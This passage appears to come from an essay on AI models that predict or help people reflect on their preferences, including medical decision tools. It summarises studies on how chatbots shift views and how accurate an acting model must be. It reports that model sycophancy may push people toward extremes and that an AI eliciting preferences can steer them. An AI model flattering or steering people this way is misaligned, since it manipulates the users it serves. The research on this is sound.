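Some critics would rather put the effort into asking people sooner. Funer and Hempeler (2026) want more investment in digital tools that help people plan ahead and record their wishes while they still can. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a personalised predictor could draft this record for the person to correct. The corrections would also test the model's predictions.

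### Helping the real person reflect

The same approach could work for extrapolation in general. An AI could help Ann learn more and then ask her what she thinks, instead of simulating what she would think if she did. The answer would clearly be hers, although the AI might have influenced it.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how language models change people's views by randomly assigning 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects including taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

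About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average change on each proposal tended to match the change in the deliberative polls, but the researchers found no such match among people who had talked about travel. In the earlier experiments, the views of GPT-5.1's simulated voters often moved in the opposite direction to those of real voters. The studies used different questions, but together they suggest that language models are better at helping people think through an issue than at predicting the views they will reach.

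However, opinions became more varied after the conversations. Their standard deviation rose by 0.10 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The discussions may not have caused all of the rise, because it was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the conversations did not.

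Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the cause. If a model agrees with whatever each person already thinks, people on both sides may become more extreme. But more variety isn't necessarily bad for extrapolation. People in a group may move towards each other because they have learned something or because they want to get along, and someone thinking alone may discover that they disagree with most people. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether people keep the views they reach, both over time and after a conversation with someone who disagrees.

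Guided reflection can also help an AI learn one person's values. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully towards others, and another nine to judge what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma. Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others they might consider, and the person explained why these did or didn't matter. After this, the model predicted the person's judgements 9 to 12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflection.

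The participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the improvement may have occurred because the model learned what they valued or because they adopted a feature it suggested. If the model asks Ann whether a respectful worker would stay out of other people's orchards, she may start to judge every case by that standard, which makes her easier to predict.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this happens to some degree whenever anyone elicits a preference. People judge a medical treatment differently when they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the two rates give the same information. Anyone helping a person decide has to choose what to mention. Kanwal and Tran want AI developers to measure and limit a system's effect on people's preferences, so that any changes are ones people endorse on reflection and don't come from manipulation.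 Endorsement alone is not enough, for the reason Carlsmith gave about brainwashing.

Using several models may not solve this, because Hewitt and colleagues found that the six they tested influenced people in very similar ways. A more direct test would be to give the helper a prediction of Ann's conclusion in advance and, with her consent, make the prediction false in a random half of cases. If she tends to reach whichever conclusion the helper was given, the helper is steering her. If she reaches the same conclusion either way, it is more likely to be her own.

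### From prompting a question to making the decision

Participants in Sim and colleagues' study imagined several uses for an AI that knew their wishes. It could ask questions to help someone work out what they want, teach people by simulating situations, defend someone's wishes in a family dispute, or decide for them with a human's approval. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a similar tool that a team in Singapore is developing. The tool suggests treatments, shows which of the person's values led to each suggestion, and points out where those values conflict.

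How accurate the model must be depends on the job. If it only suggests a question for Ann to think about, a mistake costs her a few minutes. If it acts without asking her, and a wrong action does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, it should act only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means a chance above about 91%. For something irreversible, the harm could be far more than ten times the good, and the model would also need to be right about its own confidence.

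While Ann is awake, people can ask her what she wants, so there is little reason to let the model overrule her. If she is unconscious, someone else has to decide, and that may be a relative who is right 68% of the time. A model that does slightly better could be worth consulting, especially if Ann had checked some of its answers beforehand.
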